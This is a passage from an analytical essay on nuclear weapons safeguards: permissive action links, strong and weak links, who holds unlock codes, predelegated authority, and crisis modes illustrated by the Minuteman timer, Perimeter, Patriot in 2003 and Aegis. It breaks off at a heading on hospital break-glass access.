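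Preventing someone from bypassing the lock was the harder problem. Early permissive action links (PALs) were difficult but possible to bypass, according to Bellovin. Designers later put the locks deeper inside the weapon and surrounded sensitive parts with a skin that reacts to intrusion.

By 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory had given up on an indestructible lock and started work on a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with its permissive action link (PAL). By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible, and Category D and F weapons use the idea. An unbreakable lock would have to withstand a thief who could spend months on a stolen weapon with tools and experts. A self-disabling weapon only has to detect the intrusion once and ruin a part that only a factory can replace. Entering too many wrong codes can also disable the weapon in this way.

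By 1987, specialists believed that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. If they were right, the designers had achieved Wiesner's fourth aim. No public test supports the claim. Adm. Gerald Miller had told Congress more cautiously in 1976 that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation.

Self-disablement has drawbacks. The thief still has the nuclear material. A saboteur who can reach a weapon can disable it deliberately, and a faulty sensor could disable it by accident, locking out legitimate users even if they have the correct code.

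The Army and Air Force had earlier planned far more violent methods. By 1961, troops about to be overrun were supposed to blow up their weapons with explosive charges attached to the casings, or burn them with fuel as a last resort. A 1960 Los Alamos study had found that, with certain bomb designs, an explosion in one weapon could affect the weapons next to it. By 1988, many weapons with Category D or F locks also had a command disablement system, which lets their custodians deliberately ruin them.

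### Why a frightened crew can't waive the lock

Even a commander who is certain that war has begun gains nothing by forcing a self-disabling permissive action link (PAL), because forcing the lock disables the weapon and the crew still cannot use it.

The crew also lacks the six-digit code, so two frightened officers who agree to ignore a rule still can't unlock the weapon.

Tampering is also harder to hide than it apparently was at Malmstrom, because a unit that disabled a warhead would have to explain why the warhead needed to go back to the factory.

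Only the later locks have all of these properties. With a mechanical combination lock, the code can still be kept from the people who hold the weapon, but the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy described such locks as "much more vulnerable to defeat" than Category D or F locks. The properties also last only while the code is kept away from the people with the weapon. Wiesner himself reassured the president that, if circumstances required, the American officer with the weapon could hold the combination, which would restore the earlier readiness and level of control.

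### Strong links and weak links

Modern nuclear weapons contain a second set of switches that people easily confuse with PALs. These switches prevent accidental detonation in a fire, lightning strike or crash, but they would not stop a knowledgeable thief from detonating the weapon.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official handbook, describes a barrier that surrounds the parts essential to detonation and keeps out stray electricity. Power can pass through the barrier only at strong links, which are switches built to survive severe heat, shock and voltage. The barrier also encloses weak links, which the weapon needs to detonate but which fail under milder conditions. As a fire gets hotter, the weak links fail first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way.

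Each strong link closes only when it receives its own unique signal, a pattern of long and short pulses that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. One signal shows human intent, so a person has to supply it and the weapon may not store it. The other usually comes from sensors that recognize the expected flight path. A wrong pattern locks the strong link in the safe position.

The human-intent pattern is 24 bits long, according to Bellovin, so a random string of that length would match it about once in 17 million times. Accidents can also generate regular patterns, so designers have to choose one that doesn't resemble those. Unlike the code for a security lock, the pattern isn't classified, because it guards against accidents such as lightning strikes, and secrecy would add nothing to that protection.

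Designers assume that a single strong link will fail to protect the weapon in no more than 1 in 1,000 severe accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the Pentagon's limit for a warhead in an accident. The result depends on independence, as it did with the two frightened officers. If one accident in every hundred that defeats the first link also defeats the second, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. That is why the two links respond to different patterns, and designers have to make sure that the same flaw can't affect both.

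Sandia kept these safety switches separate from the PALs, in different hardware and under different teams. According to Stevens, a single switch could not do both jobs well, because they require different timing. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while a PAL should open soon after the authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready in time.

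The military can end up bypassing a safety device that interferes with operations, as it did with the B61-5 bomb. The bomb entered the stockpile in 1977 as the first weapon to fully meet the modern safety criteria, nine years after the government adopted them. But the aging F-4 aircraft that carried it on alert in Europe had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's casing, so the bomb stood alert in peacetime without one of its two main protections against accidental detonation. By the rough figures above, this raised the risk of detonation in an accident from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

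The designers had provided the switch, so nobody had to break into anything. The decision also came from normal planning, not from a crisis that might have excused it. In the late 1980s the Pentagon agreed to equip all its nuclear-capable tactical aircraft to send the signal by 2000, and to operate under tighter procedures until then. Those procedures partly made up for the missing hardware, but they were a weaker safeguard.

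### A slow installation

Some histories state that the government finished installing PALs in Europe in September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, but later documents show that it had not. The U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows that the project still needed higher priority in March 1963. In July 1964, a month before Wiesner's expected completion date, the U.S. Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a modified plan with requirements extending to 1966.

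Many officers had opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that the president couldn't trust them, and they feared that a PAL would fail when they needed the weapon. The second fear had some basis, since the batteries and chargers for the early equipment developed reliability problems and Sandia had to send engineers to help units in Europe. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pressed for the locks, warned against putting them in every weapon system before anyone had experience with them.

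According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons closer to the front without giving Soviet forces usable bombs if the weapons were captured. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse but also encouraged commanders to put weapons in more exposed places. The net effect on safety is hard to judge, and it depends heavily on how well the early locks would have kept captors from using the weapons.

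In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. Equipping the rest took about two more years, and even then many of the locks were mechanical. In 1981, nearly 20 years after NSAM 160, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still depended on mechanical combination locks.

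Different rules applied to weapons based elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on links for those missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. Minuteman warheads still had no permissive action links (PALs) in 1988. Instead, a coded switch in another part of the missile system blocked the arming signals. This gave similar protection against an unauthorized launch but less protection for a warhead removed from its missile. Navy weapons at sea relied mostly on physical barriers and procedures, though missile submarines had received a use-control system by 1997.

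In their report on 1988, the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy told the president that the W33 artillery shell still had a combination lock, and that they expected to choose its replacement the following year. This conflicts with a common account that the last mechanical locks disappeared in 1987.

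## Who holds the unlock codes and when they are released

A coded lock moves the decision in a crisis from the crew to the people who control the code. If they send the crew the code at the first alarm, the lock no longer restrains the crew, however hard it is to pick. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) uses "hardware" for devices such as permissive action links (PALs) and "software" for the rules on who has the codes and who may pass them on. He considers the software more important than the hardware, and the people who apply the rules more important than either.

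The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis. According to Bellovin's page on PALs at Columbia University, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let them be launched without President Kennedy's permission. A coded lock would have blocked such a launch without anyone having to act, so the commander would not have needed to destroy an ally's missiles in the middle of a crisis.

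### Being able to fire and being allowed to fire

Feaver distinguishes two messages that a crew must receive before it can properly use a locked weapon. The enabling message contains the code that unlocks the weapon. The authorization message is the order to use it, from the president or someone who may lawfully act for the president. A crew that receives the order without the code is locked out. If only the code arrives, the crew is able to fire, and the only remaining safeguard is a written rule against firing without an order.

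Missile crews receive the unlock codes in the same message as the launch order. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* that the president does not carry these codes. The president's card holds a random code that only proves the caller's identity to a military command center. The center then turns the president's choice into a message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads.

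Two officers check that the order is genuine by comparing its authentication codes with a card from a safe. Arms Control Wonk (2010) supports leaving this check to people, because hackers could attack a computer that held the codes. A machine can check the unlock code because it only has to match digits, but it can't tell whether the sender had the right to send them. The crew can't judge that much better. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker would know almost nothing about why the order came, and would have to trust that someone above them had asked why.

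### Too many copies or too few

Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, described the tradeoff in a 1987 essay that Bellovin quotes. The leadership may lose control of the weapons if too many people have the codes, but an enemy can destroy the codes along with their holders if they are kept in only a few places. Cotter wrote that planners gave "high priority" to the survival of the force.

Blair notes that the declassified studies Schlosser obtained all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy both the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders. In comments that Arms Control Wonk (2008) published, Blair explained that various military commands hold all the codes for authenticating orders and unlocking missiles, so that an attack on the top headquarters can't block an authorized launch.

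According to Bellovin, fairly many people have PAL codes, but the commanders of individual weapons do not. Far fewer people have the authorization codes. Some Air Force bases apparently keep encrypted PAL codes on hand, and these are among the first items staff must destroy in an emergency.

Codes held at a distance also take time to arrive. Extremely low frequency radio, which the United States has used or considered for launch orders, carries about one bit per minute after error correction. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target. Other systems are far faster, but an attack could leave only the slow ones working.

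### Bombers, missiles and submarines

The services have settled this dilemma differently for each kind of weapon. On bomber bases, PALs protected the bombs in storage. According to Blair, crews unlocked the PALs when they loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay.

The B-1 bomber was similar. Its weapons were already unlocked at takeoff, but the crew couldn't use them without a second code. In some other aircraft the crew could operate the PALs from the cockpit, so the weapons could stay locked in flight. The B-1 lacked that feature, apparently to save money. The second code still restrained a rogue crew, but it probably gave less protection against someone who took a bomb off a parked aircraft, because the remaining lock was on the plane. The B-1 also blurs Feaver's distinction a little, since the same code authorized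 the crew to use the weapons and physically enabled them to do so.

Minuteman launch centers used to hold the code that enabled the missiles. According to the Strategic Air Command's own history of 1977, quoted in Blair (2015), the command wanted fewer crew members, which meant more frequent shifts for the rest, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule. To compensate for relaxing this written rule, the command used a technical lock, moving the enable code from the launch centers to the launch order.

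Blair says the earlier code was eight zeros and the crews knew it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), however, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Whatever the digits were, a code that the crew kept in its own launch center couldn't have stopped that crew.

Submarines went longest without an outside code because messages reach them slowly and few strangers can get near their weapons. A launch required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the cooperation of most of the crew, but until the 1990s it did not technically require a message from anyone ashore. A government commission recommended requiring such a message in 1992, and the Navy finished installing the new control device in 1997. Today the captain and the executive officer take the firing key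 from a safe whose combination nobody aboard knows until it arrives with the launch order. According to Knight-Boyle, at least four officers have to take part.

This created a new kind of lockout for the Navy. A submarine that survived a nuclear attack but never heard from headquarters could no longer fire. That risk was probably easier to accept in 1997 than ten years earlier, when a Soviet surprise attack was the main fear.

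### How many holders should have to agree

A designer can also require several code holders to act together, for example by using cryptography to split a code into three parts, any two of which are enough to reconstruct it.

Suppose that three officers hold such parts. All the numbers here are illustrative. Headquarters can reach each officer with probability *p*, which is 0.9 in peace and 0.6 in war, and whether it reaches one has no effect on whether it reaches another. The chance of reaching at least two is

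3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or 97.2 percent in peace and 64.8 percent in war. If any one officer could supply the whole code, the chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is still 93.6 percent in war.

Now suppose each officer would misuse the code with probability 0.01, again independently. Misuse includes releasing it in good faith because of a false alarm. The arrangement fails about 3 percent of the time if one officer can release the code alone, and about 0.03 percent of the time if two must agree.

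| Officers who must agree | Code available in peace | Code available in war | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 3% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 36% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 21.6% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 91.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three officers instead of one cuts misuse a hundredfold but lowers wartime availability by 29 percentage points. The better choice depends on how likely a proper order is and how bad misuse would be compared with a lockout. If a proper order is certain to come, requiring two officers is better only if misuse would be more than about ten times as bad as a lockout. If the chance of a proper order is 1 in 100, requiring two is better as long as misuse would be more than a tenth as bad.

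Adding holders often works better than lowering the number who must agree. If any two of five holders can release the code, it is available in war almost as often as if any one of three can, and misuse is about a thirtieth as likely.

Each Minuteman squadron has five launch crews and 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. According to Blair, one vote is also enough if no other crew vetoes it before a timer runs out at least 30 minutes later. This allows the last surviving crew in a squadron to carry out an order, but in peacetime it gives the other four crews at least half an hour to stop a rogue crew. Since 1977, a launch has also required the unlock code.

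All the figures in the table assume that officers' failures are independent. As with the two-person rule, that assumption is least likely to hold in a crisis. Suppose that half of each officer's 1 percent chance of misuse comes from a false alarm that would convince all of them at once. Two-of-three then fails about 0.5 percent of the time, 17 times as often as before. Raising the number of officers to five hardly helps, because the same alarm would convince the new officers too. In the American system, senior officials would hear about an incoming attack on one emergency conference call, and all of them would rely on the same warning data.

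The chance of reaching the officers falls in the same way. If one attack would cut off all three or none, the one-of-three rule works only 60 percent of the time in war, no better than a single holder. Spreading the officers across the country reduces this risk but does little to stop the same false alarm from misleading them all. An officer with a separate source of information would protect against that better than several more officers on the same call.

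### Releasing the codes early

The main lawful way to relax a coded lock is to send out the code before the order to use the weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Facing Up to First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) describes how this could have happened in Europe. NATO's nuclear warheads were stored at a few sites that a Soviet strike could destroy, so planners wanted to move them to units in the field early in a crisis. Units had to be able to collect their warheads within two hours. If the codes stayed behind, someone would later have to match each code to the right warhead during a war.

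Paul Bracken of Yale University, who had written a classified history of the PAL program for the Pentagon, saw "a strong pressure" to release the codes along with the weapons. NATO headquarters said that the codes would go out only at the last minute, with the order to strike. Bracken suspected that wartime pressure would override this plan, and said that the US military handled the codes rather casually even in peacetime.

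Bracken knew the program well, but he was predicting how people would behave in a war that never happened, and headquarters was describing a plan. Exercises provided little evidence of whether he was right, because NATO had never realistically practiced moving the warheads out.

If Bracken was right, releasing the codes early would have defeated much of the locks' purpose, since a captured weapon is useless to the enemy only while its code is somewhere else. Commanders of army corps or smaller units who had the codes could have fired before any government had decided to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists expected political leaders to refuse dispersal for this reason, which would have left the weapons in their vulnerable storage sites. In 1983 NATO's top commander, Gen. Bernard Rogers, reportedly proposed standing plans for early dispersal, but some defense ministers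 objected strongly and the idea went no further.

A lawful order can also release codes before they are needed. War on the Rocks warns that in a limited nuclear strike, crews may receive several unlock codes at once to cover backup or follow-on attacks. After the first strike, the military would already have the codes for some of the next ones when political leaders might be trying to stop the war.

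Even so, releasing a code early may be better than refusing to. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. A unit that expects to be cut off without its codes has a motive to keep a copy. If headquarters sends the codes openly, it at least knows which weapons it has unlocked.

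### Taking back control

Once other people have read a code, custodians can recover control only by relocking the weapons and giving them new codes. The military apparently also changes the codes periodically in peacetime. Cotter wrote that the management scheme let commanders take back control during a crisis as well as afterward. Since 2001 the United States has had a new code management system in full operation, including equipment for recoding and relocking weapons.

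Regaining control of unlocked weapons takes longer than unlocking them. Headquarters can unlock a whole group of weapons with one transmission, but custodians may have to visit each weapon to change its code. The most widely scattered weapons, which are also the most exposed, would probably be the last to come back under control. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile already in flight.

Changing codes also helps only after someone notices the old ones have leaked. Christopher Cooke, an Air Force officer who served with Titan II missiles, gave the Soviet Union launch codes and attack options. Blair points out that the entire nuclear force used the same ones, and that Cooke also gave away the flag word that appeared in every order to carry out the main war plan. Soviet listeners who knew the word could have recognized a launch order before American crews finished authenticating it. The military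 changed the word when the full extent of the betrayal emerged.

### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

A weapon might also accept a code that its owner doesn't know. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share PAL technology with Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Pakistanis suspected American-made parts might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* carried the same account.

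The suspicion was technically plausible, since some American PALs accept codes that disable a weapon as well as codes that unlock it. A buyer who couldn't examine every part of the device couldn't rule out an extra code. Nothing in the report suggests that Washington planned to include one, but Pakistan would have had to worry about a foreign government locking it out of its weapons, probably during a crisis with India. That worry alone could have made its commanders trust the weapons less.

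NATO allies had accepted American locks for decades, but those warheads belonged to the United States and everyone knew who had the codes. Ukraine was in a less comfortable position after the Soviet Union broke up. It had a large nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes.

Pakistan never had to decide, because the United States concluded that it couldn't legally share the lock technology. State Department officials and others argued that a transfer would violate the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and American law, and some in the administration feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. Many of the U.S. government's nuclear experts had favored sharing them anyway, because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

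Lewis recalls a 1999 proposal, prompted by Pakistan's military coup, to declassify basic information about PALs instead. A country could then build its own locks and know every code they accept, though its first locks might be easier to bypass than Sandia's.

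## Crisis modes written in advance

Releasing unlock codes early is dangerous partly because someone has to make that decision during a crisis. A crisis mode lets people make it in advance, at a calmer time. A complete crisis mode has six parts.

| Part | What it settles | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event permits the mode | Anyone frightened enough can claim that the moment has come |
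| Authority | Who may invoke it | Users waive their own safeguards |
| Relaxation | Which safeguards loosen, and how far | One emergency excuses everything |
| Compensating control | What tightens in exchange | Protection simply falls |
| Record | Who learns of it, and when | Headquarters relies on a safeguard that is off |
| Return to normal | What ends the mode, and who checks | The mode becomes the usual way of working |

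The emergency clause in the missile safety rules covers few of these parts. The commander on the spot decides what to do and reports afterward. But the same rules contain several real crisis modes, which are much more precise.

### Readiness levels in the missile force

Current U.S. Air Force missile safety rules normally require two launch control centers that can monitor each silo and cancel a launch command. If a fault leaves only one, someone must lock the affected missiles in a safe position by hand, or the remaining center must switch to single-center operations. In peacetime, this mode removes the center's ability to launch, because no other center could overrule it. The crew erases the launch codes, and the launch panel may hold only the code for cancelling a launch. Any panel that could send a launch command stays at the support base, and both officers stay awake.

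At certain readiness levels set in advance, the same fault leads to a different result. Headquarters can send launch-capable panels to the center for what the rules call emergency combat capability. The center can then launch again, but a second crew has to join the first.

| | Normal operations | One center left, peacetime | Emergency combat capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers able to monitor and cancel | At least two | One | The two-center rule does not apply |
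| What the installed panel can do | Launch or cancel | Cancel only | Cancel only, until headquarters directs otherwise |
| Officers on duty | Two | Two | Four, if launch-capable panels are present |
| Officers awake | At least one | Both | At least two |
| Who authenticates an order | Both officers | Both officers | Both crews |

The crew cannot declare this mode's trigger itself, and the extra crew is a clear compensating control. But the mode replaces officers in another center, who could cancel a launch from miles away, with a second crew that sits in the same room and hears the same alarm. In the earlier illustration, each officer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to join an unauthorized act. Four officers who decided independently would all be willing once in a trillion cases. If fear spreads, so that each further officer agrees half the time once the others have, the chance rises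 to 1 in 8,000, only four times better than the 1 in 2,000 for two frightened officers. The rules also describe authentication by both crews only as a procedure, whereas a cancel command from another center physically stops the launch.

These provisions have barely changed since the U.S. Air Force edition of 1996. One exception lets a single center keep its launch codes temporarily at high readiness, if it moves to the four-person arrangement as soon as it can. In 1996 this applied only in "predetermined" readiness conditions. The current text drops that word from the exception and refers to conditions that headquarters or emergency procedures specify, which may leave more room to decide at the time. The current edition also more firmly bars the Air Force from loosening the rules or changing them on its own. Neither edition describes how a center leaves emergency combat capability, beyond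 tying the launch-capable panels to the readiness level.

The readiness levels probably correspond to the five DEFCONs, which run from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. According to Air & Space Magazine, the United States and Canada adopted them in 1959 after communications mix-ups in an air-defense exercise. Raising the level triggers many scripted plans at once, which is fast but imprecise. On September 11, 2001, the military knew that a worldwide DEFCON 3 was a poor response to hijacked airliners, but it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases. The plans offered no quick way to add guards without raising nuclear readiness, so the order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert and set off routines that restricted the president's movements.

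### The one-vote timer

A missile crew votes for a launch by turning keys and switches together, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. A launch normally takes votes from two crews, but a single vote starts a timer so that a squadron's last surviving crew can still carry out an order. The missiles launch when the timer runs out unless another launch center cancels the command.

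The 1996 edition set a minimum delay of 30 minutes for the Peacekeeper missile and one type of Minuteman control system, and six hours for the other type. The current edition covers only the Minuteman III and sets a minimum of 30 minutes. The stated purpose of the delay is to give the other centers time to recognize a lone vote and stop it. Crews who see signs of an unauthorized launch command must start cancelling it immediately. According to Blair, crews could once set the timer themselves, but when the Air Force modified the centers, it kept the timer and removed that ability.

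Nobody has to declare that war has begun for this mode to work. The check weakens only as other crews die or lose contact. If each of the other four crews has a 90 percent chance of catching an unauthorized vote, and they act independently, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases. If only one of them is left, it misses the vote once in 10. If none is left, the vote always takes effect. (These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the unlock code, which a rogue crew would also need.)

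A longer delay gives the other crews more time but puts the missiles at greater risk. If each missile has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed in its silo during each half hour of war, the enemy would destroy a fifth of the force during a 30-minute delay and 93 percent during a six-hour delay. Planners who accepted six hours must have expected the attack to be over quickly, or cared much more about stopping a rogue crew than about the last center's ability to retaliate.

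The timer can't distinguish dead crews from crews cut off by a broken cable. The 2010 fault in Wyoming, which disconnected a center from 50 missiles, lasted nearly 45 minutes, longer than the minimum delay. A similar fault could keep other centers from vetoing a vote, although it might also block the vote. The timer also doesn't help against a false order that every crew believes, because no crew would veto it.

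### Authority that passes when the president is silent

Eisenhower's planners wrote a crisis mode in case a Soviet attack killed the president or cut him off. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the final instructions to late 1959. The instructions gave the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

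According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the trigger required both that a nuclear attack on the United States had actually occurred, as confirmed through procedures the president had approved, and that it was impossible to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

A commander's options then depended on the target. A summary for President Johnson, which the National Security Archive published, shows that senior commanders could act without consulting him against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines about to fire. If the Soviets attacked US forces overseas, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as the survival of his command allowed. If he could not, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was also under attack.

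Other limits covered how commanders used their authority, reported its use and gave it up. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a 1957 draft that required commanders to use no more weapons than necessary and to report to the president immediately. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. The Atlantic Command's instructions also required it to warn manned forces that it might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

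*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower himself repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons through accident or misinformation. He objected that giving this authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

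Even carefully worded instructions could not settle what counted as an attack. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The commander could confirm that a nuclear explosion had happened, fail to reach Washington, and start a war while following the instructions. McNamara thought only the president should decide, yet a year later he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions.

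President Kennedy left it unclear whether the arrangement was still in force. His adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. According to Blair, Kennedy worried about his standing at the Pentagon if he overruled a revered general like Eisenhower. He neither signed new letters nor revoked the old ones, which had the same practical effect as consenting to them. Gen. Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy. A crisis mode should probably lapse when the person who authorized it leaves office, unless the successor renews it.

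The instructions also went out of date. By 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. That October, Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional reply to a conventional attack. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old orders "dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed, so the orders had stayed in force without support from the people who would carry them out. Secrecy probably contributed, because few people could read the instructions and object.

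Soviet leaders disliked giving generals this kind of authority, according to Blair, and built a system to automate retaliation instead. The system, Perimeter, reportedly entered service in 1985 and stays switched off until a senior official activates it in a crisis. By one developer's account, it then monitors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects an explosion and the links are down, launch authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, who can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces. Accounts conflict on how automatic Perimeter is, and some former officials have said the Soviet Union rejected the fully automatic version.

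Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes a hasty launch less likely. A leader who sees an uncertain warning can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. This reduces the urgency that makes people drop a safeguard. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near headquarters could meet both of the system's main conditions, by setting off the sensors and cutting the communication links. If a launch also requires a human decision, as some accounts report, the final safeguard would then be a few officers underground, who would have to decide whether the evidence of an attack was real.

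### Patriot in 2003

No one has used these nuclear modes in a war. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, gives better evidence of how people use a crisis mode in combat. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator approves, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how the automatic mode of the Army's Patriot missile system went from an exception to standard practice. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode except in certain Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles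 because the engagements were too fast for people to manage step by step. After the war, the Army kept using the mode while reducing its crews' experience and training.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. But it also fired on two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

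Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an 18 percent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The same errors look rare when measured against friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so there was one mistaken engagement for about every 20,000 flights.

Both figures are right, and together they show that the trigger failed to account for the numbers of incoming missiles and friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. At the same error rate, a battle with 900 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights would produce an expected 0.05 mistaken engagements, against 900 chances to save lives. The mode suited that kind of battle much better than the one in Iraq.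 A trigger that accounted for these numbers might have kept crews in semi-automatic mode for most of the campaign, although ballistic missiles arrive so fast that switching late would have led to deaths too.

The Patriot crews were poorly prepared to serve as a backup safeguard. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be almost cut off from other radars. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' awareness of other air traffic. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the policy on human control.

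After the Tornado incident, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything could fire. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

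The improvised safeguard gave one action two meanings, "get ready" and "fire". The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule left Patriot largely unusable. The rule did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but when the Air Force imposed it, nobody knew that none would come.

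### Aegis and battleshort

The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls air defense on cruisers and destroyers, can also fire automatically, but preparing it to do so is kept separate from permitting it to, which requires a separate switch. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, describes the system in his book *Army of None* (2018). The ship's officers write rules, called doctrine statements, that tell the computer how to treat a track based on characteristics such as speed, altitude and heading. The officers can have the computer recommend a response, wait for a person's approval or, in the most automatic setting, fire by itself.

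A keyed fire-inhibit switch sits between all of these settings and the missiles. When the key is in the safe position, no missile can launch, whatever the computer's output. The crew can load and test an automatic setting without enabling it to fire, and a sailor can stop further launches without finding the right menu. Patriot's standby order came close to this design but lacked a control used only to permit firing.

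A firing key doesn't prevent a mistaken attack if the person holding it is misinformed. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was not firing automatically. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and reported that it was descending, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The captain turned the firing key because he believed their reports.

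Battleshort switches deal with a smaller risk. Radars and other military electronics shut off automatically when they overheat or draw too much current. In battle a shutdown may be worse than the damage, so the switch overrides the automatic shutoff. NASA borrowed the idea for the first Moon landing in 1969. Flight director Gene Kranz had staff block the main circuit breakers in Mission Control's building, and later said he would rather have burned the building down than let a breaker open at a critical moment.

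In the earlier inequality, the loss from misuse is usually a ruined radar, so a local operator can reasonably hold this authority. The greater danger is that the crew will forget to switch the protection back on. Suppose overheated equipment has a 10 percent chance of burning out in each hour that it runs without protection. An override that lasts through a ten-minute attack has a less than 2 percent chance of destroying it. If the crew leaves the override on for a day, the chance rises to 92 percent. A timer that restored the protection after 15 minutes, unless someone renewed the override, would prevent most of that damage. It could also shut the radar down in the middle of a long battle, so it would need to sound a loud warning first.

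### Break-glass access in hospitals

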